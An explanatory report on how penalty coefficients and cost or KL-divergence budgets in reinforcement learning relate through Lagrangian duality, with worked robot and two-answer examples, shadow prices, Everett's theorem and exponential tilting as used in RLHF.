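# Penalty coefficients and budgets as Lagrangian duals in reinforcement learning

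## What are a penalty coefficient and a budget?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and collecting a numerical score called the reward. Training pushes the agent toward whatever raises the reward, even if it has unwanted side effects. Designers have two standard ways to limit these side effects. They can subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the amount of the side effect times a fixed number called the penalty coefficient. Or they can leave the reward unchanged and cap the amount of the side effect. This cap is called the budget. Under the right conditions, Lagrangian duality, a part of optimization theory, lets them convert a budget into a penalty coefficient and vice versa.

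The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the setting as a loop. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent picks actions according to a policy π, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. R(π) is the average total reward over a run under policy π, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

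The usual example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of ways learning systems could cause accidents. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a negative reward for knocking it over, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. So the paper suggests discouraging "change to the environment" in general, either by favoring low-impact ways of doing the task or by giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact.

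Change has to be measured against something. If the room is compared with how it looked at the start, the agent will resist every change, including those that other people make. It is better to compare the room with what would have happened under a trusted baseline policy, π₀. Standing still is the obvious candidate, and it works for a cleaning robot. It works badly for a robot carrying a heavy box, and worse for a car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a driving agent that does nothing on a highway will likely crash. In such cases the designer needs a baseline policy that acts, such as one that is clumsy at the task but known to be safe.

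### The same restriction, written twice

Whatever measure of damage the designer settles on, call it the cost, and let C(π) be the total cost that policy π runs up on average. For the robot, let it be litres of water on the floor. The penalized problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

with a coefficient λ ≥ 0 that the designer fixes beforehand. The budgeted problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

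with a budget d. (When the agent acts over many steps, the second form is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP.) Lindner and colleagues study the first form. Their agent receives the specified reward minus λ times a measure of how far the current state deviates from the baseline's state.

A person can understand a budget of two litres without seeing the reward function, but the effect of a penalty coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards. A coefficient of 3 means three points of reward per litre. If a programmer multiplies all rewards by ten, the coefficient must also be multiplied by ten to have the same effect, while the budget stays at two litres. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make this a main objection to fixed penalties in deep learning, arguing that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, whereas a constraint level has the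 units of the thing it limits.

With a penalty, an agent may also accept the unwanted outcome if it brings enough reward. Bista's example is a collision penalty of −100. A budget is stricter, but it limits only the average cost, C(π). A policy that spills four litres in half its runs and nothing in the other half meets a budget of two litres. Bista therefore distinguishes limits on expected cost from limits on the probability of a violation, and both from the requirement that the system never enter an unsafe state. This report covers only limits on averages.

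As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot has three options. The direct route earns 10 points and spills four litres. A slow detour earns 4 points and spills two litres, because the box clips a smaller vase. Standing still earns nothing and spills nothing.

| Option | Reward R | Cost C (litres) | R − λC at λ = 1 | at λ = 2.5 | at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
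| Detour | 4 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot must commit to one option and has a budget of two litres, it takes the detour. No penalty coefficient λ would make it choose the detour, because the detour beats the direct route only when λ is above 3 and beats standing still only when λ is below 2. The robot takes the direct route when λ is below 2.5 and stands still when λ is above 2.5.

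Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in practice. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, but with a fixed step size the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. They say the useful range of λ can be small and hard to find. In the robot's case the range is empty, so a smaller step size would not help.

### Budgets on divergence from a baseline policy

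The cost so far compares states of the world. The other common restriction compares behaviour: it limits how far the agent's choice probabilities may drift from those of the baseline policy. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi_0(a \mid s)\big]$$

We let the policy act and, for each action it takes, subtract the logarithm of the probability the baseline would have given that action from the logarithm of the probability the policy gave it. We then average these differences. The average is in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and positive otherwise.

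If the baseline gives each of two actions probability 0.5 and the new policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats when averaged over the policy's choices. Averaging over the baseline's choices instead gives about 0.51. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that practitioners call it "KL distance". The order also matters for behaviour. With the policy first, the divergence is large when the policy often does things the baseline would almost never do, and infinite if the policy does anything the baseline would never do.

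Most readers will have met this quantity, without knowing it, through Lambert's subject, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a language model to write answers that score well with a second model, which has learned to imitate human judgments. The scoring model is imperfect, and a language model trained too hard to raise its scores can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. So developers subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the new model close to the baseline policy, a frozen earlier version of itself, usually the one produced by instruction training. To estimate the divergence, they sample an answer from the model in training, add up the log-probabilities it gave to the words, and subtract those the frozen model gives to the same words. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization in the field as of 2026.

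For divergence, the coefficient is written β and the budget ε. The pairs then look like this.

| Restricted quantity | Penalized problem | Budgeted problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated cost | maximize $R(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$ | maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le d$ |
| Divergence from the baseline policy | maximize $R(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$ | maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) \le \varepsilon$ |

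The rows have the same form but protect against different things. Suppose the baseline robot topples the vase in one run out of a thousand and the new policy topples it in one out of a hundred. If that is the only choice in the run, the divergence is only about 0.014 nats, but the expected spillage is ten times higher. Conversely, a robot that carries the box with its left arm, when the baseline nearly always uses its right, may diverge a lot and spill nothing.

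### The Lagrangian and the bound

To connect a penalized problem with a budgeted one, write the budget into the objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

This is the Lagrangian. It charges the policy λ points for every unit of cost above the budget and credits it λ points for every unit below. Since λd does not depend on the policy, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for a given λ is also the policy that solves the penalized problem with coefficient λ. The maximum itself, as a function of λ, is the dual function:

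$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

Now let P* be the best reward that any policy can earn within the budget. Every λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on it, and the proof takes two lines:

$$C(\pi) \le d \;\Rightarrow\; R(\pi) \,\le\, R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big) = L(\pi, \lambda)$$

$$P^{*} = \max_{C(\pi) \le d} R(\pi) \,\le\, \max_{C(\pi) \le d} L(\pi, \lambda) \,\le\, \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda) = g(\lambda)$$

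The first line holds because a policy within the budget makes the bracket zero or negative, so subtracting λ times the bracket cannot lower the score. The last step in the second line drops the budget and takes the maximum over all policies, which cannot lower it. This result, called weak duality, needs no assumption about the shape of the problem. It also applies to a divergence budget, with β, KL(π‖π₀) and ε in place of λ, C(π) and d.

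At λ = 0 the budget has no influence, so the bound g(0) is the best reward without any restriction. The tightest bound, D*, is the smallest value of g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0, and finding it is the dual problem. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) uses this step on decision problems that would separate into easy subproblems if those subproblems did not share a resource. It replaces the shared limit with a penalty. Any non-negative penalty gives an upper bound on the true optimum, and minimizing over penalties tightens that bound.

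The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) sets out the same construction and adds that g is convex, because for any fixed policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and g is the maximum of these lines. Every local minimum of g is therefore a global minimum, even when the search over policies has poor local optima. But evaluating g even once means solving a full penalized problem.

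For the robot with a budget of two litres, the lines are 10 − 2λ for the direct route, 4 for the detour and 2λ for standing still. Their upper edge is a V with its lowest point at λ = 2.5, where g = 5. The best single option within the budget earns 4, so the gap is 1. This is the same problem in which no coefficient could produce the detour. If the robot may toss a fair coin between the direct route and standing still, it earns 5 points and spills two litres on average, which closes the gap. However, at λ = 2.5 the direct route, standing still and every random mix of the two have the same penalized score, so the budget is still needed to pick out the fair coin.

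The λ at the bottom of the curve is the multiplier, or dual variable. It takes the same place in the formula as the penalty coefficient, and some authors use the terms interchangeably. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), which searches for a policy and a λ together, calls its multiplier "a penalty coefficient". Here, a coefficient is a number that someone fixes by hand, while a multiplier is one that someone solves for, or that an algorithm keeps adjusting, so that the policy meets a budget. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price.

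### Minimizing the dual by "dual ascent"

From here on, the policy maximizes reward, the multiplier is never negative, and the Lagrangian subtracts the multiplier times the overshoot. Under this sign convention, the dual function is at or above the budgeted optimum, so we minimize it over the multiplier.

Optimization textbooks and most of deep learning minimize a loss, so their signs are the reverse of those used here. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lectures, the dual function is therefore a lower bound to be maximized. Ramirez and colleagues likewise minimize over the model and maximize over the multipliers. Setting the loss to −R(π) translates between the two conventions. The whole Lagrangian then changes sign, maxima become minima, and the duality gap keeps its size.

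The name of the standard algorithm comes from the loss-minimizing side. Dual ascent raises the multiplier when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers it when there is slack:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where η is a step size. For someone who minimizes a loss this is a step uphill on the dual function. For someone who maximizes reward the same arithmetic is a step downhill. Authors mix the two vocabularies without harm. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimizes over λ and maximizes over policies, then describes its update as "projected dual ascent". That paper also states its constraint as a score that must reach a threshold, as Paternain and colleagues do, so its Lagrangian has a plus sign and its multiplier rises when the score falls short. The direction of the pressure on the policy is the same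 in all of these. Setting η to zero gives back the fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues observe, since the multiplier then never leaves its starting value.

A rule for adjusting λ is useful only if there is a right value for it to reach. Paternain and colleagues warn that when the duality gap is large, the best multiplier may be unrelated to the specified limit. A budget may have no coefficient that yields the same policy, or it may have many. If the robot must commit to a single option, no coefficient produces the right behaviour for a budget of two litres. For a budget of four litres, the direct route is best, and every coefficient from zero to 2.5 is consistent with it.

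## Why is the coefficient the price of the budget?

Whether a budget has one matching coefficient, several or none depends on how the best achievable reward changes as the budget grows. Write that reward as a function of the budget:

$$v(d) = \max_{C(\pi) \le d} R(\pi)$$

This function is the frontier. It never falls, because any policy that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Its slope v′(d) is the shadow price, the extra reward per unit of extra budget. If some coefficient λ matches the budget d, and the frontier has a definite slope there, then the two numbers are the same:

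$$v'(d) = \lambda$$

### A smooth example

Suppose an agent can incur any cost c ≥ 0, and the best reward it can earn at cost c is 10√c. The first unit of cost adds 10 to the reward, the second about 4, and the third about 3. Reward always rises with cost, so an agent with budget d spends all of it, and the frontier is v(d) = 10√d, with slope 5/√d.

Now drop the budget and charge the agent λ points per unit of cost. It maximizes 10√c − λc. The score peaks where a little more cost earns exactly what it is charged:

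$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{c}} = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = \frac{25}{\lambda^2}$$

The designer makes the agent stop at cost d by setting λ = 5/√d, the slope of the frontier at d. For a budget of 4, the coefficient is 2.5. Raising the budget to 4.1 increases the best reward from 20 to about 20.25. This gain of about 0.25 is the coefficient multiplied by the 0.1 increase in the budget.

The price is accurate only for small changes in the budget. Raising the budget from 4 to 9 adds five units, which would be worth 12.5 points at 2.5 points each, but the reward rises by only 10, from 20 to 30. Cutting the budget from 4 to 1 removes three units, which would be worth 7.5 points, but the reward falls by 10.

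Boyd and Vandenberghe show that the error always has this direction. Suppose the duality gap at budget d is zero, so that some multiplier λ brings the dual bound down to v(d). Changing the budget to d′ adds λ(d′ − d) to the Lagrangian of every policy, and so to the bound. Weak duality holds for the new budget too, which gives

$$v(d') \;\le\; v(d) + \lambda\,(d' - d) \quad \text{for every } d'$$

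If the multiplier is large, tightening the budget will therefore reduce the reward substantially, but loosening it may not increase the reward much. If the multiplier is small, loosening the budget slightly will gain little.

The same inequality shows that the multiplier λ is the slope of the frontier at d, provided the frontier has a single slope there. When d′ is above d, dividing both sides by d′ − d shows that the gain per unit of added budget is at most λ. When d′ is below d, the divisor is negative, so the inequality flips and the loss per unit of budget removed is at least λ. Both ratios approach the slope as d′ approaches d, so the slope must equal λ.

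### The touching line

We can picture the inequality by plotting each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Policies with the same penalized score R − λC lie on a straight line of slope λ, and a higher score means a higher line. The policy that maximizes this score is therefore the last one that a line of slope λ touches as it slides upward.

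In the example, the line of slope 2.5 touches the frontier at cost 4 and reward 20. It crosses the vertical axis at 10, which is the penalized score. The line's height at any budget d is the dual function g(λ) for that budget, so the dual problem is to choose the slope λ that minimizes this height. Any gap that then remains between the line and the frontier at d is the duality gap.

A steeper line touches further left, where cost is lower. Since 5/√d grows without limit as d shrinks, a budget of zero would require a vertical line, so no finite coefficient brings the agent's cost to zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe exclude vertical lines in convex problems with Slater's condition, which requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. No such policy exists when the budget is zero and costs are never negative.

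### An unused budget has price zero

Give the box-carrying robot from the vase example a budget of ten litres. Its best option is still the direct route, which spills four. More budget would be worth nothing, so the shadow price is zero. The general rule, complementary slackness, is

$$\lambda\,\big(C(\pi^{*}) - d\big) = 0$$

where π* is the best policy within the budget and λ is the multiplier at the bottom of the dual function. It holds whenever the duality gap is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe's proof, in the signs used here, is one chain:

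$$R(\pi^{*}) = g(\lambda) \;\ge\; R(\pi^{*}) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi^{*}) - d\big) \;\ge\; R(\pi^{*})$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so both inequalities are equalities and the middle term must be zero. If the best policy leaves some of its budget unused, the coefficient must therefore be zero. The coefficient can also be zero when the policy uses the whole budget, as it is for the robot's budget of four litres.

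Economists knew these rules before they were used in machine learning. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) traces shadow prices to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich and his 68-page booklet *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939). Kantorovich wanted to plan factory output with limited machines and materials. He showed that an optimal plan has a number for each resource, which he called a "resolving multiplier", equal to the amount by which one more unit of that resource would lower the minimum cost of production. Western economists did not learn of this work until the late 1950s or early 1960s, and by then they had rediscovered much of it. In the linear production model Koopmans describes, no good has a negative price, and any good that is not fully used has a price of zero.

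Kantorovich also saw that planners could use these numbers to coordinate decisions across departments. A department that pays the right price for steel may need no quota for it. A penalty coefficient has the same use. The agent receives a charge per unit of cost but no budget, and if the charge is right, its total cost still ends up at the budget.

### Everett's theorem

The derivation of the price assumed a zero duality gap. One direction of the match needs no such assumption, as Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed while working at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Washington. For one cost, the theorem is this:

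*If a policy π̂ maximizes R(π) − λC(π) for some λ ≥ 0, then π̂ earns the highest reward of all policies whose cost is at most C(π̂).*

For the proof, take any policy π that costs no more than π̂. Since π̂ has the best penalized score,

$$R(\pi) - \lambda C(\pi) \;\le\; R(\hat\pi) - \lambda C(\hat\pi)$$

Rearranging gives

$$R(\pi) \;\le\; R(\hat\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi)\big) \;\le\; R(\hat\pi)$$

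The last step holds because neither λ nor the bracket is negative. The proof doesn't require the policies to form a convex set, or the reward and cost to be smooth or even continuous. It works even if there are only three policies to choose from. The same proof works for several costs, each with its own coefficient, and for a cost that measures divergence from a baseline policy.

Solving a penalized problem therefore also solves a budgeted one. With a coefficient of 1 in the square-root example, the agent's policy has a cost of 25 and a reward of 50, and no policy with a cost of 25 or less has a higher reward. But the designer learns the budget only afterwards, by measuring the cost.

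The theorem requires an exact maximizer, which training rarely finds, but the proof also works for an approximate one. If the penalized score of a policy π̂ is within δ of the best possible, the same steps show that its reward is within δ of the best reward for its own cost.

To hit a chosen budget, the designer has to search. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, describe the procedure implicit in Everett's paper: guess the multipliers, solve the penalized problem, compare the resulting costs with the budgets, and guess again until they are close enough. With a single cost this is easy to organize, because raising the coefficient can never raise the cost of the selected policy. To see why, let π₁ be optimal for λ₁ and π₂ for a larger λ₂. Each beats the other at its own coefficient, and adding the two inequalities gives

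$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\big(C(\pi_1) - C(\pi_2)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

The designer can therefore start with one coefficient that is too low and one that is too high, and keep halving the interval between them. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce such a search on a neural network that was supposed to keep half of its connections. They started from coefficients that left 25% and 85% of the connections, and needed five halvings to reach 50%. Each halving required solving the penalized problem again.

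With several costs, the multipliers can't be found by halving an interval. Brooks and Geoffrion note that Everett left the choice of multipliers largely open in that case. Their method takes the solutions found so far, finds the best weighted mixture that meets the budgets on average, and uses the shadow prices from that smaller problem as the next guess for the multipliers.

### A budget that no coefficient matches

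Everett's theorem goes from coefficients to budgets. The converse would be that every budget has a coefficient that produces its best policy, and the robot with a budget of two litres is already a counterexample. Three other policies make it easier to see why:

| Policy | Cost | Reward | Score at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
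| Bold | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 |

If the agent has to commit to one policy and has a budget of 3, the middle policy is best. For a coefficient to select it, the middle policy must score at least as well as both others:

$$4 - 3\lambda \ge 2 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \le \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad\quad 4 - 3\lambda \ge 10 - 8\lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \ge \tfrac{6}{5}$$

No value of λ satisfies both. The penalty selects the bold policy when λ is below 1 and the cautious policy when λ is above 1. The two policies tie at λ = 1.

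This happens because the returns to cost increase. The first three units of cost add two-thirds of a point each, and the next five add 1.2 points each. Any price low enough to justify the first three units therefore also justifies the next five. Koopmans identified increasing returns to scale, where large factories are more productive than small ones, as the most conspicuous limitation of the linear and convex models he was describing.

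On the plot, the line through the cautious and bold policies has slope 1 and reaches a height of 5 at cost 3. The middle policy sits at 4, so a line lowered from above always touches one of the other two policies first. The one-point difference is the duality gap. If the middle policy earned 6, it would lie above the line, and any coefficient between 4/5 and 4/3 would select it. Randomizing between policies also closes the gap, as it did for the robot.

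Complementary slackness can fail here too. With a budget of 5, the middle policy is still the best choice and leaves two units unused. Yet the dual function reaches its minimum of 7 at λ = 1, while the true optimum is 4. A positive multiplier therefore doesn't imply here that the best policy uses its whole budget.

Operations researchers noticed the problem soon after Everett's paper came out. In his abstract, Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but he conceded that it does not find one for every problem. A letter to the same journal, *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, disputed the label. It gave simple problems with a non-convex objective in which each penalized problem is easy to solve, but there seems to be no way to combine the answers into a reasonable approximation of the budgeted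 solution. These examples are consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee a solution near a given budget. Another letter, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution to an Integer Programming Problem*, specified the limit for yes-or-no choices, such as which projects to fund. For these choices, the method can produce an optimal solution only if that solution is a corner of the convex set defined by the linear constraints.

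Brooks and Geoffrion agreed that the right multipliers do not exist for many practical problems, but thought that some multiplier might still bring the costs close enough to the budgets to be useful. Whether one does depends on how many policies lie along the upper edge of the plot. If there are thousands, the nearest reachable policy may be almost as good as the one the designer wanted, but if there are only three, it can be very far away.

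Even when the frontier is smooth, a coefficient equal to its slope can fail to select the desired policy. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, rewritten in terms of reward with a constant added, the frontier is v(d) = 1 − √(1 − d²) for budgets between 0 and 1. At a budget of 0.6, the best reward is 0.2 and the slope is 0.75. But with a coefficient of 0.75, the policy with cost 0.6 scores −0.25, while the policies with costs 0 and 1 score 0 and 0.25. The frontier gets steeper as the budget grows, so the line of slope 0.75 touches it from below, and the desired policy scores worst of all the policies on the frontier. Ramirez and colleagues use the example to warn about neural networks, whose training problems are typically non-convex.

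### One coefficient, many or none

A frontier is concave if it never gets steeper as the budget grows, and strictly concave if it also has no straight stretches. If the frontier is concave, then at every budget inside the range, at least one line touches the frontier and lies on or above all the policies. The slopes of these lines are the coefficients that match the budget, and they range from the frontier's slope just to the right of the budget to its slope just to the left.

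This settles when the map between budgets and coefficients is one-to-one. Over the range where extra budget still buys extra reward, the frontier has to be strictly concave and differentiable. Differentiability leaves only one slope at each budget, so no budget has two coefficients. Strict concavity means that no slope occurs twice, so no coefficient serves two budgets. The square-root frontier passes both tests, which is why λ = 5/√d can be inverted to d = 25/λ². (Two different policies may still have the same cost and reward. The match is between numbers, and it does not determine which of those policies the agent will follow.)

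| Frontier at the budget | Coefficients matching the budget | Budgets matching the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and strictly concave | One | One |
| Kink | A whole interval | One, for coefficients inside the interval |
| Straight stretch | One | The whole stretch |
| Flat, with budget to spare | Zero only | Every budget past the point where reward stops rising |
| Below a line joining two other policies | None | – |

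In the earlier version where the middle policy earns 6, suppose the agent can blend neighbouring policies, so that straight lines connect the three points. The frontier then rises by 4/3 of a point per unit of budget up to a kink at 3, and by 4/5 of a point per unit from there up to 8.

At the kink, the agent stays at cost 3 when a designer raises the coefficient from 0.9 to 1.3, but drops to cost 0 at 1.4. The shadow price has two values here, because one more unit of budget would gain 0.8 points and one unit less would lose about 1.33. For a budget of 3, the dual function is flat at its minimum from 0.8 to 1.33, so a search for the multiplier can stop anywhere inside that interval and get the right policy.

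Straight stretches cause more trouble for a fixed penalty. Suppose the budget is 5. At the matching coefficient, 0.8, every blend of the middle and bold policies has the same penalized score, 3.6, so the agent may end up anywhere between cost 3 and cost 8. At 0.81 it goes to 3 and at 0.79 it goes to 8, so tuning the coefficient cannot hold it at 5. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in a convex problem, the constrained solution minimizes the penalized loss when the right multiplier is used as a fixed coefficient. On a straight stretch, many other policies also minimize that loss, and most of them either exceed the budget or leave part of it unused.

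## When does a divergence budget have exactly one matching coefficient?

Whether a cost budget has a matching coefficient depends on which policies are available. If the agent can choose its probabilities freely, however, every KL divergence budget above zero, up to the largest useful one, has exactly one matching coefficient, and the best policy has a simple formula. Not all other divergence measures have these properties.

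We consider a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers. Answer y has reward r(y), and the baseline policy gives it with probability π₀(y). We leave out answers that the baseline never gives, because any policy that might give one would have infinite divergence from the baseline. We also assume that at least two of the remaining answers have different rewards.

### Exponential tilting

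For a coefficient β > 0, the policy that maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This operation, called exponential tilting, multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1. If one answer earns a point more than another, tilting multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(1/β).

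To prove that this policy is the best one, take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z(\beta)$$

Now put this expression into the penalized score of an arbitrary policy π. The baseline probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(\beta) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\beta)$$

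The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the only maximizer.

By Everett's theorem, π_β is also the best policy for a budget equal to its own divergence. Here it is the only best policy, because every other policy has a strictly lower score. The match therefore determines the policy as well as its reward and divergence. The remaining question is which budgets equal the divergence of some tilted policy.

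### How the divergence changes with the coefficient

The calculation is easier in terms of t = 1/β. Let ψ(t) be the logarithm of the average of e^(tr) under the baseline. Its first derivative is the average reward of the tilted policy, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. Taking the average of log(π_β/π₀) under π_β gives the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = t\,\psi'(t) - \psi(t)$$

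When we differentiate this with respect to t, two terms cancel, and the result is t times the variance. Since dt/dβ = −1/β², the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r)}{\beta^3}$$

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove the same identity one state at a time, for a method that fine-tunes pretrained control policies. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their derivative is their β times the variance and has the opposite sign. They conclude only that the divergence never falls as their β rises. If at least two answers differ in reward, the divergence strictly increases, because the tilted policy gives every answer some probability and so the variance is positive.

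When β is very large, the tilted policy is almost the baseline, and the divergence is close to zero. As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, in the proportions that the baseline gave them. The divergence then approaches

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = -\log \pi_0(\text{best answers})$$

where π₀(best answers) is their total probability under the baseline. Between zero and ε_max, the divergence takes each value once, so each budget in that range has exactly one β. If the baseline gives the best answers a total probability of one in a thousand, the range ends at about 6.9 nats. For a long text that the baseline would write with probability 10⁻³⁰, it ends at about 69 nats.

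At or above ε_max, the agent can already earn the highest possible reward, so a larger budget doesn't increase it. A coefficient of zero then gives this reward, but if several answers tie for the best, it no longer determines the policy. The agent may always give the same one, which can make its divergence exceed the budget.

No finite coefficient matches a budget of zero, just as in the square-root example. For budgets in between, the coefficient is again the slope of the frontier, which is close to a square root when the budget is small:

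$$v(\varepsilon) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] + \sigma_0 \sqrt{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}$$

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the reward under the baseline. If the baseline's rewards follow a bell curve, both formulas are exact for every budget, and there is no ceiling because there is no best answer. With a standard deviation of one point, a budget of 2 nats then has a coefficient of 0.5. Halving the coefficient to 0.25 quadruples the divergence to 8 nats.

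### Two equally likely answers

Suppose the baseline gives a good answer with reward 1 and a bad answer with reward 0, each with probability 0.5. The ceiling is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

| β | Probability of the good answer | KL divergence (nats) | Variance of the reward | dKL/dβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.197 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.105 | −0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.018 | −1.13 |
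| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.6926 | 0.00005 | −0.05 |

The policy from the first KL divergence example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a divergence of 0.37 nats, fits between the second and third rows. Its odds are nine to one, so 1/β = ln 9, and β is about 0.455.

The match is exact, but the divergence is harder to use to determine β when β is small. Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 0.28 nats to the divergence, while halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 adds less than a thousandth of a nat. A designer who measures a divergence of 0.69 nats in this example learns that β is small, but would need a very precise measurement to recover its value.

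### Solving for the coefficient

When the designer starts with a budget, the dual function gives the matching coefficient. The best penalized score is β log Z(β), and the Lagrangian adds βε for the budget:

$$g(\beta) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] + \beta\varepsilon$$

Its derivative is the budget minus the divergence of the tilted policy:

$$g'(\beta) = \varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\Vert\, \pi_0), \qquad g''(\beta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r)}{\beta^3} > 0$$

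The function is therefore strictly convex, and for a budget between zero and the ceiling, it has a single minimum, at the β where the tilted policy's divergence equals the budget. In the two-answer example with a budget of 0.33 nats, the function gives upper bounds of 0.95 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.91 at β = 0.25. The lowest bound, at β = 0.5, equals the tilted policy's reward, so the duality gap is zero. If the budget is above the ceiling, the derivative is positive at every β, and the minimum is at β = 0.

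With most cost budgets, each guess at the coefficient requires solving a new penalized problem. Here, the dual function depends only on the rewards of the baseline's answers. Someone who can sample from the baseline and score the samples can estimate the coefficient without training a policy at all. (Adaptive controllers instead look for it during training.)

Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, built a learning algorithm on this dual. Their agent moves through many states, and they restrict how far its new distribution over states and actions may diverge from the one in the observed data. They call this limit the maximal information loss. They also require that the new state distribution be one that the agent would actually maintain under its new policy. The multipliers for this requirement turn out to be a value function V, which estimates how promising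 each state is. The best new policy multiplies the old probability of an action by e^(δ/η), where η is their name for β. In place of the reward, δ is the immediate reward plus the change in value that the action brings:

$$\delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a] - V(s)$$

The algorithm collects data, minimizes the dual over η and the value function together, computes the new policy and repeats. The dual has the form given above, with δ in place of r and the observed data in place of the baseline. Peters and colleagues say the dual is convex after rewriting it in terms of 1/η, but it is convex in η, not in 1/η. In the two-answer example, the rewritten function levels off at 1 as 1/η grows, which a convex function with a lower minimum cannot do. The error doesn't affect the solution, because changing variables creates no extra minima and the rewritten function still has only one.

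Estimating the expectation from N samples gives each sample a weight of 1/N, so if a single sample is the best, the estimated ceiling on the divergence is log N nats. A thousand samples therefore cannot give a positive coefficient for a budget above 6.9 nats, even if the true coefficient is positive.

The budget in relative entropy policy search also limits each update separately. When the method is repeated, each round's policy becomes the baseline for the next, so the agent can end up far from where it started. The starting policy still affects the result. In a simulated table tennis task where the agent chose among strokes, Peters and colleagues found that a policy with an initial success rate of about 24% could get stuck at about 39%, while a better starting policy reached up to about 59%. One would expect this from a method that reweights the actions in its data, but the experiment does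 not isolate that cause.

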